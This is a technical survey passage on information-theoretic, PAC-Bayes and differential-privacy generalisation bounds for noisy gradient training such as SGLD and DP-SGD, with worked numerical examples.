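The argument is loose in two ways besides counting what every step reveals. Passing from the sample to the minibatches adds information about which examples each step used, although this is not information about the sample. Using L also counts the entire gradient as information about the sample, including the part that any other sample would have produced.

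### One example at a time

Bu and colleagues replace the information about the whole sample with the information about each example Z(i):

expected gap ≤ (1/n) × sum over i of √(2R² I(W;Z(i)))

The generalisation gap is an average of n terms that each involve a single example, so the basic bound can be applied to each term with n = 1. When the examples are independent, the resulting bound is never worse than the original, because the information about each example sums to at most I(S;W) and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The new bound omits information that the weights carry only about examples jointly, which does not affect the gap because each term involves only one example. For example, if the weights reveal only whether two fair coin flips agree, they carry one bit about the pair but nothing about either flip.

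The improvement can be infinite. Suppose the model is a single number, the mean of n data points from a normal distribution, and the loss is the squared distance to a data point. The mean is an exact function of the data, so I(S;W) is infinite, but each point contributes little to the mean, so I(W;Z(i)) is only about 1/(2n). Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* that the bound is still not tight, because it shrinks as 1/√n while the true gap shrinks as 1/n. Under an extra condition on the loss, they prove bounds that scale with the information rather than its square root.

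The gain for SGLD is smaller. If each step uses one example, in an order fixed beforehand, an example contributes only at the steps that use it. With a constant step size, every example contributes equally, and the result equals the bound of Pensia and colleagues. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the examples used early contribute much more than the later ones, so averaging the square roots of the contributions tightens the bound. Negrea and colleagues put the gain at a factor of order √(log n), which comes to about 1.7 for a single pass over 50,000 examples.

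### Forecasting the gradient

All of these bounds for SGLD still contain L. Negrea and colleagues remove it with a data-dependent prior. The average KL divergence from the distribution Q of the trained weights to a prior P is never less than the mutual information. A prior that predicts training well therefore gives a good bound. Negrea and colleagues pick m training examples at random, let the prior use them, and apply the basic bound to the other n − m:

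expected gap ≤ √(2R²/(n − m) × average D(Q‖P))

In principle, conditioning on m examples can only weaken the bound, because W carries at least as much information about the remaining examples once those m are known. But the divergence then depends on the actual gradients rather than the worst case. In the applications, the best choice is m = n − 1, which leaves out a single example.

The prior imitates the training run. It has the same noise and the same order of minibatches, and it starts each step from the weights that training has actually reached. Where a batch contains the held-out example, the prior uses the average gradient of the other n − 1 examples in place of the missing gradient. The resulting error in the batch gradient is the incoherence ξ(t), and the step costs βη‖ξ(t)‖²/4. (Negrea and colleagues print half this amount, but two Gaussians with variance 2η/β and centres η‖ξ‖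 apart have the larger divergence.)

Suppose n = 50,000, the batches have 100 examples, and the held-out example is number 7. One pass over the data takes 500 steps, and 499 of the batches omit number 7. For those batches, the prior contains every example that training uses, so it gives the same gradient. The two Gaussians for the next weights are therefore identical, and the KL divergence between them is zero. The weights before such a step may already depend on number 7, but the chain rule counts only the divergence that the step adds.

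In the remaining batch, 99 of the 100 gradients are known. If the gradient of example 7 differs from the average by a vector of length 1, the forecast for the batch is off by 0.01. With β = 50,000 and η = 0.01, the step contributes 0.0125 nats. Reaching a total step size of 100 takes 20 passes, whose contributions add up to 0.25 nats, so the bound on the gap is √(0.25/2) = 0.35. This is a tenth of the bound from Pensia and colleagues' method for the same run.

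In real networks the improvement can be greater. Negrea and colleagues found squared incoherences between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than squared gradient norms. However, the held-out example adds the same amount to the bound in every pass regardless of the sample size n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows if β, the step size, the batch size and the number of passes are fixed.

### Variance instead of length

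The forecast works because it subtracts the part of the gradient that the examples share. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Generalization Capability of SGLD Using Properties of Gaussian Channels*, achieve something similar without a forecast. For a random signal X, independent standard normal noise N and a noise scale m,

I(X + mN; X) ≤ Var(X)/(2m²)

where Var(X) is the average squared distance of X from its mean. Pensia and colleagues in effect use the squared length of the signal, which is larger whenever the mean is not zero. A constant signal can be very long and still carry no information.

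Wang and colleagues split the data into fixed minibatches before training and bound the information about each batch separately. Each step then adds at most βη/4 times the variance of the batch gradient to the information bound for the batch it uses, and nothing to the others. If the variance is 1 for a single example and 0.01 for a batch of 100, the run in the previous example adds 25 nats per batch, and the generalisation bound is again 0.35. Their stated rate of 1/n assumes a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of passes, this bound also stays constant as n grows.

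The variance here is taken over the random weights as well as the random data. If the noise sends runs into different valleys of the loss, with different typical gradients, the difference increases the bound as though the data had caused it. Incoherence doesn't have this problem, because it compares gradients at the same weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They changed 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels on 5,000 images, then trained three-layer networks until they fitted every training label. The bound was vacuous throughout, but it rose with the share of changed labels, as the true gap did. They also trained 27 networks with different step sizes, widths and depths. The rank correlation between the bound and the true gap was 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the bound of Negrea and colleagues. So the gradient variance gives some information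 about which networks generalise better, even where the bound is vacuous.

They also recover part of what is lost by using the whole path. For a version of DP-SGD that uses each example at most once and releases only the final weights, they prove that each later step shrinks the information about an early example by at least a fixed factor.

### Telling training examples from ghosts

Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed a different way to measure information. Draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training sample, and leave the other out as a "ghost". The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the trained weights carry about the coin tosses U for someone who already has all 2n examples. For a loss between 0 and 1,

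expected gap ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

Limiting this information also protects privacy, because guessing the coins is a membership attack, an attempt to find out whether a given record was in the training data. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) uses Fano's inequality to limit how accurately an attacker can guess. If the bound on the gap is 0.1, the CMI is 0.005 nats per pair, and an attacker guesses on average at most about 55% of the coins correctly.

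Each of the n coin tosses carries at most log 2 nats, so the CMI cannot exceed n log 2, whereas I(S;W) can be infinite. For example, a classifier might compare a single number with a threshold that the training method sets exactly at one of the training points. If the data are continuous, the threshold gives that point to unlimited precision, so I(S;W) is infinite. Given all 2n points, however, the threshold can take only 2n values, so the CMI is at most log(2n). With n = 50,000, this is 11.5 nats, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.021.

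Haghifam and colleagues prove that the CMI never exceeds I(S;W). But the CMI bound has a larger constant, so it is tighter than the basic bound only when the CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W). They also give a refined version that removes this disadvantage as the number of ghosts per training example tends to infinity.

The analysis of Langevin dynamics with full gradients combines the coins with a data-dependent prior. The prior uses all 2n examples and every coin except one, U, which leaves two possible training sets that differ in one example. To predict the full gradient, it averages the gradients of the two candidate examples, giving weight π to the candidate selected when U = 1, where π is its current estimate of the probability that U = 1. If ζ is the gradient of that candidate minus the gradient of the other, the prediction is off by (U − π)ζ/n.

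The path provides evidence about the coin. After each step, one can compare the actual move with the moves the two candidates would have produced, and adjust π towards the better fit. Once π is close to the truth, the forecast is nearly exact and further steps add almost nothing to the bound, even if the gradients remain large. In the experiments of Haghifam and colleagues, the bound stayed below 1 even under severe overfitting.

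This learning helps only when the path gives information about how the coin landed. In the earlier example with full gradients, the divergence between the two possible runs was at most 0.002 over all of training, so π would stay near 1/2. The test therefore prevents a large bound from growing further but has little effect on a bound that is already small.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2020), in *On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, extend the method to minibatches. Steps that omit the chosen pair again add nothing to the bound. The authors calculate that their bound is tighter than that of Negrea and colleagues once the average of (U − π)² falls to 1/8, half its value for a blind guess.

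They also change the prior when ζ is very long, using a mixture of two Gaussians, one at each possible move, instead of a single Gaussian centred between them. With a blind guess between the two moves, a step then adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, however long the gradient is. In the running example, the mixture is better when the difference between the two gradients is longer than about 14. This partly answers the objection that logistic regression has no finite L. The bound averages over pairs, so a few examples with very large gradients no longer make it infinite.

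*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) puts the mutual-information, single-example and conditional bounds in one framework, derives some of them as special cases of others, and shows which are tighter.

### Compressing the model in the proof

Attias and colleagues constructed convex problems in which the CMI bound does not shrink with n, although good algorithms do generalise. The number of weights in these problems grows much faster than the sample size, so the weights can encode which example in each pair was used for training.

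Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, get round this by bounding the information in a compressed copy of the model. They multiply the weights by a random matrix, chosen without looking at the data, which reduces them to a short list of numbers. They then blur these numbers, for instance by adding noise, and map them back to the original space. If the compression changes the expected gap by at most ε, then

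expected gap of the original model ≤ CMI bound for the compressed model + ε

A single number is enough for the problem of Attias and colleagues. If the weights lie in a ball of radius r and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the new bound is 8Lr/√n, which is 0.036 for L = r = 1 and n = 50,000. The rate slows to n^(−1/4) for a wider class of non-convex problems, in which the loss depends on the weights through a linear function.

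The compressed copy exists only in the proof. Its generalisation gap must be similar to the original's, but its loss need not be low, so it may be useless as a model. It also doesn't protect anyone's data if the original weights are public. Attias and colleagues showed that for some data distributions, an attacker can identify many training examples from the weights of any sufficiently accurate model. Sefidgaran and colleagues show that no attacker can reliably do this from the compressed copy, and they conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation in these problems.

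They also apply the method to versions of SGD and SGLD that train only within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. The bounds depend on the noise, the step size, the difference between training and ghost gradients, and the remaining uncertainty about the coins. Haghifam and colleagues use largely the same quantities.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Mutual information is an average, so it is low even for a method that usually ignores the data but memorises it in one run out of ten thousand. Pensia and colleagues give a high-probability bound, but it divides the information by the allowed probability of failure. With 10 nats of information and n = 50,000, the expected generalisation gap is at most 0.01, but the high-probability bound only limits the chance of a gap above 0.1 to about 4%.

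Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, use a stricter measure. For each possible setting of the weights, take the highest density that any training sample gives it. The maximal leakage is the logarithm of the integral of these highest densities over all weights. It is zero if every sample leads to the same distribution, and it is never less than the mutual information. For a loss between 0 and 1,

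P(gap of at least t in either direction) ≤ 2 exp(leakage − 2nt²)

With a leakage of 10 nats, the probability of a gap above 0.1 is at most 2e^(−990).

Keeping the leakage that low is difficult. Like Pensia and colleagues, Issa and colleagues add up the leakage of each step. They remark that their formula for Gaussian noise dampens the effect of a large L when the model has many weights. But if the gradient step is short compared with the total noise, the formula is about √d × ηL/σ per step, which still grows with the number of weights. In the running example with 1.6 million weights, that is about 20,000 nats per step, compared with 125 nats of mutual information. Since 2nt² is at most 100,000 for n = 50,000, the bound is vacuous after five steps.

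Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, avoids the dependence on d if L limits the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The leakage per step is then about √2 × ηL/σ in high dimensions, or 22 nats for L = 1. But this limit is much stricter than the same limit on the gradient's Euclidean length. A gradient of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 1.6 million weights has a sum of about 1,265, which raises the leakage to 28,000 nats per step.

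## Guarantees from PAC-Bayes

Like the leakage bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all but a small fraction of training samples, but they depend on the average log ratio of the densities of the posterior Q and the prior P instead of the maximum. The prior is usually the distribution of the run's starting weights. Weights that fit the training sample only by accident are rare under the prior, so a run can find them only by concentrating on a tiny part of the weight space, and injected noise limits this concentration.

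### The theorem

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. For weights w chosen in advance and any λ > 0, the average of exp(λ(L(w) − L_S(w))) over training samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The same limit holds if one also averages over w drawn from P, because P is the same for every sample. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, then moves from P to Q with the inequality behind the mutual-information bounds, which holds for any function g:

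average of g under Q ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^g under P)

Put g = λ(L − L_S). With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every posterior Q then satisfies

average gap under Q ≤ λ/(8n) + (D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ

One must choose λ before seeing the data. If D(Q‖P) cannot exceed some known number K, the best choice is λ = √(8n(K + ln(1/δ))), and the bound becomes

average gap under Q ≤ √((K + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

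For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 nats gives a bound of 0.10, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 100,000 nats.

This form averages over the random weights. Maurer and colleagues also state a single-draw form, which replaces D(Q‖P) with the log ratio ln(q(w)/p(w)) at the weights w that the run produced. The single-draw form holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of w. Unlike the averaged form, which holds for all posteriors at once, it applies to one training method fixed in advance.

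A sharper version avoids the choice of λ. Write kl(a‖b) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Then

kl(average training error ‖ average true error) ≤ (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n

If the training error is zero, this bounds the true error by 1 − exp(−(D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n). When the divergence is small, the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The logarithm is only 9.1 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

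Two Gaussians show what the divergence charges for. Let the prior have mean zero and variance s² in each of d coordinates. Let the posterior have mean m and a standard deviation r times as large as the prior's. Then

D(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2s²) + (d/2)(r² − 1 − ln r²)

With d = 1.6 million and s² = 0.001, moving the posterior's centre a distance of 1 from the prior's adds 500 nats to the KL divergence. Making the posterior 24% narrower than the prior in every direction adds about 100,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. A large network can therefore have a useful PAC-Bayes bound only if the posterior is nearly as wide as the prior in most directions in weight space.

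### Why the Gibbs posterior fits the theorem

For a given λ, the best posterior minimises the average training loss plus D(Q‖P)/λ. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior G with β = λ. Let Z be the average of exp(−λL_S) under the prior, which physicists call the partition function. The density of G is then the prior density times exp(−λL_S)/Z, and taking logarithms gives

D(Q‖G) = λ × (average training loss under Q) + D(Q‖P) + ln Z

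Since ln Z does not depend on Q, minimising the PAC-Bayes objective is the same as minimising D(Q‖G), which is zero only at Q = G. The objective's minimum is −(ln Z)/λ.

So the stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics with matching regularisation is the best possible compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. At a larger inverse temperature β, the same fall in training loss justifies a larger divergence from the prior. Alquier warns against choosing the temperature by minimising the bound when the bound is loose, since the resulting Gibbs posterior may predict poorly. The theorem does not require this choice, because it holds for every Q and the λ in the bound need not equal the β used in training.

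### Weight decay makes early gradients fade

A finite run does not reach the Gibbs posterior, so one needs another way to limit the divergence. Mou and colleagues track it during training, with the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights as the prior. In continuous time, the gradient of the training loss drives the distribution of the weights away from the prior. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero while the noise spreads them out, and if the decay coefficient is κ = 1/(βs²), the two balance exactly at the prior. Together they then draw any other distribution back towards it. Mou and colleagues prove that

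rate of change of D ≤ (β/2) × (average squared gradient length) − (κ/2) × D

A gradient at time t therefore contributes to the divergence at time T with a factor exp(−κ(T − t)/2). The chain-rule bound has no such decay factor, but its constant is smaller, β/4 instead of β/2.

With β = 50,000 and s² = 0.001, κ is 0.02. Suppose the gradient of the training loss has length 1 until the total step size reaches 10, and length 0.1 afterwards. At a total step size of 100, the divergence is at most 112,000 nats and the bound on the gap is 1.06. At a total step size of 1,000, the divergence is at most 25,000 nats, of which the early gradients contribute only 12, and the bound on the gap is 0.50. Longer training improves the guarantee here because the contribution of the large early gradients decays. If the gradient kept its length of 1 forever, the bound on the divergence would level off at β/κ = 2.5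 million nats, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

A second reason the weight decay must match the prior is that the proof would otherwise have to count the prior's pull on the weights as part of the gradient. In a network with 1.6 million weights, this would add 0.64 to the squared gradient length at the start of training, even though the pull carries no information about the data.

The theorem for discrete SGLD has the same form, with β in place of β/2, so the bounds above grow by a factor of about 1.4. It uses the lengths of minibatch gradients, which include sampling noise. Its prior changes slightly at each step, on a schedule fixed in advance, to match the discrete updates. Mou and colleagues also treat training without weight decay by letting the prior widen as the noise accumulates, but the influence of early steps on the bound then decays much more slowly. With a constant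 step size, a step taken 1% of the way through a long run counts about a third as much as the last one.

### A prior learned from the data

A prior centred on good weights would be closer to the posterior than one centred on zero. But if the centre depends on the training sample, so does the prior, and the proof fails at its first step. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, found that an existing algorithm, Entropy-SGD, uses the training sample to choose the centre.

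Entropy-SGD searches for wide valleys by maximising the local entropy at the current weights w. The local entropy is ln Z for a Gaussian prior centred at w, where Z is the average of exp(−τL_S) over that prior and τ is an inverse temperature. Since −(ln Z)/τ is the smallest value of the PAC-Bayes objective for that prior, maximising the local entropy finds the prior that minimises the bound. The resulting bound is invalid because the prior depends on the training data. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the algorithm overfitted random labels at the noise level its designers recommended, which corresponds to τ = 200 million.

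Their remedy is to choose the centre by a differentially private method, so that it cannot be closely tailored to the sample. For an ε-private prior, the right-hand side of the sharper theorem becomes

(D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n) + 2 × max(ln(3/δ), nε²))/n

so privacy adds about 2ε² once nε² exceeds ln(3/δ). To obtain it, Dziugaite and Roy add Gaussian noise to the updates of the centre as well, which turns the method into SGLD on the local entropy. With the temperature they use for these updates, a draw from its stationary distribution is private with ε = 2Mτ/n, where M is the range of the loss. For M = 4, n = 60,000 and τ = √n, this gives ε = 0.033, and privacy adds only 0.002 to the bound.

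Dziugaite and Roy tested the method on MNIST with the digits grouped into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. A convolutional network had a test error of about 2% and a bound of about 3%, and it did not overfit random labels even after thousands of passes through the data. However, they call the bound optimistic because it assumes that SGLD has reached its stationary distribution, which nobody could check. The strong noise also made the test error five to ten times higher than that of SGD.

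Part of this penalty may be unnecessary. Entropy-SGD without the extra noise did well on both true and random labels at τ = 20,000. Even with the extra noise, the formula would give ε = 2.7 at that temperature, and the privacy term alone would be 14. Dziugaite and Roy conclude that differential privacy may be too conservative for this purpose.

### A bound that holds at any time

Harel and colleagues return to a prior fixed in advance and bound the divergence without tracking the gradients during training. For a fixed training sample, let p(t) be the distribution of the weights at time t. Training starts from the prior, so p(0) = P. Suppose the Gibbs posterior G at inverse temperature β is a stationary distribution of the training process, meaning that weights that start out distributed as G stay distributed as G.

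The first step is to show that the run never moves away from G. Take one draw from p(t) and one from G, and let both train for a further period. The first draw then has the distribution of a later moment in the run, while the second still has distribution G. Since the same training acts on both, the divergence cannot grow, so

D(p(t)‖G) ≤ D(P‖G)

This is a general form of the second law of thermodynamics. It holds even if the run never comes close to G.

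The theorem needs the divergence from P, however, not from G. The log ratio of G to the prior is −βL_S − ln Z. Averaging over the weights at time t gives

D(p(t)‖P) = D(p(t)‖G) − β × (average training loss at time t) − ln Z

Averaging the opposite log ratio over the starting weights gives

D(P‖G) = β × (average training loss at the start) + ln Z

Combining the three lines cancels ln Z, the one quantity that nobody can compute for a large network:

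D(p(t)‖P) ≤ β × (average loss at the start − average loss at time t)

The weights can thus move at most β nats from the prior for each unit by which the training loss has fallen. Since the loss is never negative, dropping the last term leaves a limit that does not depend on t. Inserting it into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives

average gap ≤ √((β × expected initial loss + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The formula does not include gradient norms, the number of weights or the training time. Earlier bounds that relied on the stationary distribution required the run to have nearly reached it. The initial loss varies slightly from sample to sample, so a strictly valid bound requires either an upper limit on that loss known in advance or the sharper theorem.

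A classifier that starts by giving ten classes equal probability has an initial cross-entropy of ln 10 = 2.3. With β = n = 50,000, the bound is 1.07. For two classes, the initial loss is ln 2 = 0.69 and the bound is 0.59. Reducing the ten-class bound to 0.1 would require lowering β to about 430. In the running example, the mutual-information bound of Pensia and colleagues required β = 40 to reach 0.1, and a longer run would require an even smaller β.

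The single-draw version follows from the same argument, using the largest log ratio instead of the average. The largest initial loss that the prior allows then replaces the expected initial loss. With cross-entropy loss and Gaussian initial weights, this maximum can be infinite, so the guarantee for a single network needs a bounded loss or bounded weights.

### What the argument requires

The proof needs a formula for the stationary distribution. Continuous Langevin dynamics has one, but SGLD with finite steps converges to a somewhat different distribution with no known formula, and existing estimates of the discretisation error weaken the bound too much for it to be useful. A Metropolis test, which accepts or rejects each proposed step at random, restores the exact Gibbs posterior. The noise may vary with the loss, as long as the stationary distribution remains known. For example, if the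 noise variance is proportional to L_S + α, the term βL_S becomes (β + 1) ln(1 + L_S/α).

The dynamics must also stay fixed, because lowering the temperature during training changes the stationary distribution. The divergence from the new distribution may be larger than the initial divergence.

Finally, the regularisation must match the initialisation. With Gaussian starting weights, this means using the same weight decay as in the bound of Mou and colleagues. Alternatively, the weights can start uniformly distributed in a box and reflect off its walls. A mismatch adds the divergence between the starting distribution and the prior implied by the regulariser. This divergence is proportional to the number of mismatched weights, so small mismatches add up in high dimensions, but a mismatch in one small layer adds less. If the starting variance is 10% too small in each of 1.6 million weights,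 the mismatch adds 4,300 nats, enough on its own to raise the bound to 0.21.

Harel and colleagues argue that the required weight decay is weak, and they found that it had no significant effect on training at practical timescales. They also argue that some restriction of this kind seems essential for a guarantee that holds at all times, since a sufficiently expressive network without regularisation will probably fit random labels eventually.

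Training can start and end close to the prior and still generalise poorly in between. Harel and colleagues construct a process that starts at the prior and has a stationary distribution only ln 2 nats away from it, yet after one step its weights have a generalisation gap that does not shrink as the sample grows. Their proof rules this out because the Gibbs posterior limits the divergence in both directions.

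### The same bound for random labels

A network's predictions before training are unrelated to the labels, so shuffling the labels barely changes the initial loss. The bound is therefore nearly the same for true and random labels. Maurer and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are vacuous when β exceeds n, the range in which large networks can fit either kind of label.

The sharper PAC-Bayes theorem shows why the limit lies near β = n. With random labels in ten classes, every classifier has a true error of 90%. Reaching zero training error therefore requires a divergence of at least about n ln 10 nats, which is as much information as the labels contain. A run that starts with a loss of ln 10 can diverge from the prior by at most β ln 10 nats, so it cannot memorise the labels unless β is at least about n. The threshold is the same for two classes. At β = n/2, the noise keeps the average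 training error on random two-class labels at 11% or more.

The guarantee reflects a real obstacle to memorisation below the threshold, but above it the guaranteed accuracy is no better than guessing, even for a network that has learned true labels and predicts new ones well. Keeping the average loss at time t in the formula does not help, because that loss is close to zero in both runs once the networks fit their labels.

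### The area under the loss curve

Maurer and colleagues reply to their own objection with a bound that depends on how the training loss falls as the temperature falls. Let ℓ(γ) be the average training loss under the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ. At γ = 0 this is the average loss under the prior. Differentiating −ln Z with respect to the inverse temperature gives exactly ℓ(γ), and ln Z is zero at γ = 0, so

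−ln Z = area under the curve ℓ from 0 to β

The second derivative of −ln Z is minus the variance of the training loss, so the curve never rises. Averaging the log ratio −βL_S − ln Z under the Gibbs posterior gives

D(G‖P) = (area under ℓ from 0 to β) − βℓ(β)

This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the height of its end point. The identity is well known in statistical mechanics, but Maurer and colleagues write that work on generalisation seems to have overlooked it. Applied to the Gibbs posterior, the bound of Harel and colleagues is β(ℓ(0) − ℓ(β)), the area of the rectangle that encloses this region. The region would have that area if the loss stayed at its initial value until the end point.

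For a made-up example, take two classes, n = 50,000, and the error rate itself as the training loss. Both curves start at 0.5. With true labels, the loss falls in a straight line to zero at γ = 8,000 and stays there. With random labels, it reaches zero only at γ = 160,000. At β = 200,000, four times n, both Gibbs posteriors fit their training data perfectly. The sharper theorem with δ = 0.05 then gives:

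| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error at β = 200,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve (nats) | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Bound on the true error from the area | 3.9% | 55% |
| Area of the rectangle (nats) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bound on the true error from the rectangle | 86% | 86% |

Each area is that of a triangle, for instance ½ × 8,000 × 0.5 = 2,000. The bound for random labels is correct, since their true error is 50%. The bound stays informative above β = n because the loss is already zero, so neither area grows as β increases, while the rectangle keeps getting wider.

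Once the loss has reached zero, the Gibbs posterior is the prior restricted to weights that fit every training example, and the area is minus the logarithm of those weights' share of the prior. In the example, a fraction e^(−2,000) of the prior fits the true labels and a fraction e^(−40,000) fits the random ones. Weights that fit the true labels are far more common, and we can see this in the noisy runs at small γ, where the loss on the true labels falls quickly.

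A training run gets the benefit only to the extent that it approaches the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the divergence from G has fallen to a fraction c of its starting value. Maurer and colleagues prove that

D(p(t)‖P) ≤ c × β × (average initial loss) + (1 − c) × (area under ℓ from 0 to β)

At the start c = 1, which gives the bound of Harel and colleagues. In the example with true labels, if the run has reached zero training error, the bound on the true error is 21% for c = 0.1 and 5.8% for c = 0.01. A colder run needs a smaller c for the same bound, because c is multiplied by β.

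To estimate the area, one can train at several temperatures and add up rectangles, each as high as the loss at the hotter end of its interval. Since the exact curve never rises, this can only overestimate the area. With runs at γ = 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, the estimate for the true labels is 2,672 nats instead of 2,000, and the bound rises from 3.9% to 5.2%. But real runs only approximate the Gibbs posteriors. A rigorous bound must allow for the resulting errors in the losses and add the divergence of the final run from its Gibbs posterior. Known limits on these errors are far too weak at practical step sizes, so Maurer and colleagues use runs on random labels to calibrate the area heuristically.

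## Guarantees from differential privacy

Most of the guarantees described so far do not protect a person whose record is unusual. Differential privacy covers every record in every dataset, so the noise must hide the largest change that any one record could cause. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the training method, sees the final weights, and may control all the other training data.

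To achieve differential privacy, Abadi and colleagues limit each record's influence at every training step. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network, so noise added only once, to the finished weights, would have to be sized for the worst case and would ruin the model.

### One step of DP-SGD

Their method, DP-SGD, repeats the following steps:

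1. Choose a batch by including each of the n training examples independently with probability q = b/n, which gives b examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient g to length C, by dividing it by the larger of 1 and ‖g‖/C. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation mC in every coordinate, and divide by b. The number m is the noise multiplier.
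5. Move the weights by −η times the result, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging them over the batch. This limits the length of the step but not the share of it that comes from any one example. If one gradient in the batch is far longer than the rest, it still largely determines the direction of the average.

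SGLD does not need to clip, and it sets its noise by temperature. In DP-SGD, the noise that reaches the weights has standard deviation ηmC/b, which equals the SGLD noise when

β = 2b²/(ηm²C²)

A DP-SGD run with a constant step size is therefore SGLD with clipped gradients at this inverse temperature. For the running example (η = 0.01, β = 50,000 and batches of 100), clipping gradients to length 1 corresponds to a noise multiplier of 6.3. Halving η halves the noise in DP-SGD but divides it by only √2 in SGLD.

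The privacy loss does not depend on the number of weights d, but the damage to the model does, because the noise has length about √d × mC/b before it is multiplied by the step size. Larger batches reduce this length. With 1.6 million weights, m = 4 and b = 500, it is about ten times the greatest possible length of the averaged gradient.

### The privacy cost of a run

The log ratio of two Gaussian densities, calculated in the first section, is itself normal, with mean D and variance 2D. In the privacy literature this log ratio is the privacy loss. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, turn this into a definition. Let P and Q be the output distributions for two neighbouring datasets, and let r be the ratio of their densities. The Rényi divergence of order α is

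D_α(P‖Q) = log(average of r^α under Q)/(α − 1)

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to rare outcomes. A method has ρ-concentrated differential privacy if this divergence is at most ρα for every α above 1. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance Δ apart, the divergence is exactly αΔ²/(2σ²), so

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²)

This is the same expression as the KL cost of a noisy step, except that Δ must now be the largest possible shift. The costs of successive steps add up, even if later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε is at most exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ gives the conversion to ordinary differential privacy:

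ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

In the running example with full gradients clipped to length 1, ρ is 0.002, and for δ = 0.00001 the run has ε = 0.31.

Random batches reduce the cost further, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. Let p₀ be the density of the next weights if the batch omits the record, and p₁ the density if the batch includes it. When the record is in the dataset, the density is (1 − q)p₀ + qp₁, which is p₀ multiplied by 1 + q(p₁/p₀ − 1). For small q, the divergence from p₀ is about half the average square of q(p₁/p₀ − 1), so

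cost per step ≈ (q²/2) × (e^(1/m²) − 1) ≈ q²/(2m²)

Using 1% of the data per step divides the privacy loss by 10,000 rather than 100. The approximation holds only when q is small and the noise multiplier is well above 1, and it fails at very high orders α.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, m = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps. The formula gives ρ = 10,000 × 0.0001/32 = 0.031, so ε = 1.23. Their method, the moments accountant, tracks the Rényi divergence at several orders and gives 1.26. The best general composition theorem available at the time gave 9.34, and without the privacy gained from random batches, ε would be above 400.

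These figures are for adding or removing a record. Replacing one can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C instead of C, which raises ρ by a factor of up to four. Even so, the running example with batches of 100 has a ρ of only about 0.002, the same as with full gradients. The simple minibatch argument for stability gave a divergence of 1 for this run. The privacy calculation gives a tighter bound without requiring tiny steps, because it treats the other examples in the batch as known, so the only unknown is whether the batch includes the replaced one. One clipped gradient in a batch of 100 shifts the step by 0.16 standard deviations of the noise.

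The calculation assumes independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues note that in practice the data are shuffled and split into batches for efficiency, which their analysis does not cover. The calculation also counts the privacy loss from releasing every intermediate set of weights, whereas a hidden-state analysis counts only the loss from releasing the final set. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proves that, under a hidden-state analysis, the privacy loss for convex losses on a bounded domain eventually stops growing as training continues.

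### Privacy for free

Bayesian inference already uses randomness, which may be enough for privacy without extra noise. Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) prove in *Privacy for Free* that if the log-likelihood of every possible record lies between −B and B, then releasing one sample from the posterior is 4B-differentially private, with δ = 0.

The proof works for any Gibbs posterior, and it also explains the privacy of the data-dependent priors in the previous section. If the loss lies between 0 and M, replacing a record changes the training loss by at most M/n, so the factor exp(−β × training loss) changes by at most e^(βM/n). The normalising constant can change by the same factor in the opposite direction. The density of any set of weights therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε, with

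ε = 2βM/n

At β = n with the loss capped at 4, ε is 8. Reaching ε = 1 with 50,000 examples requires lowering β to 6,250. Wang, Fienberg and Smola calculate the resulting loss of accuracy for well-behaved models with few parameters. With enough data, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4B/ε times the best achievable, which is a factor of two at ε = 4B, where the temperature does not need to change.

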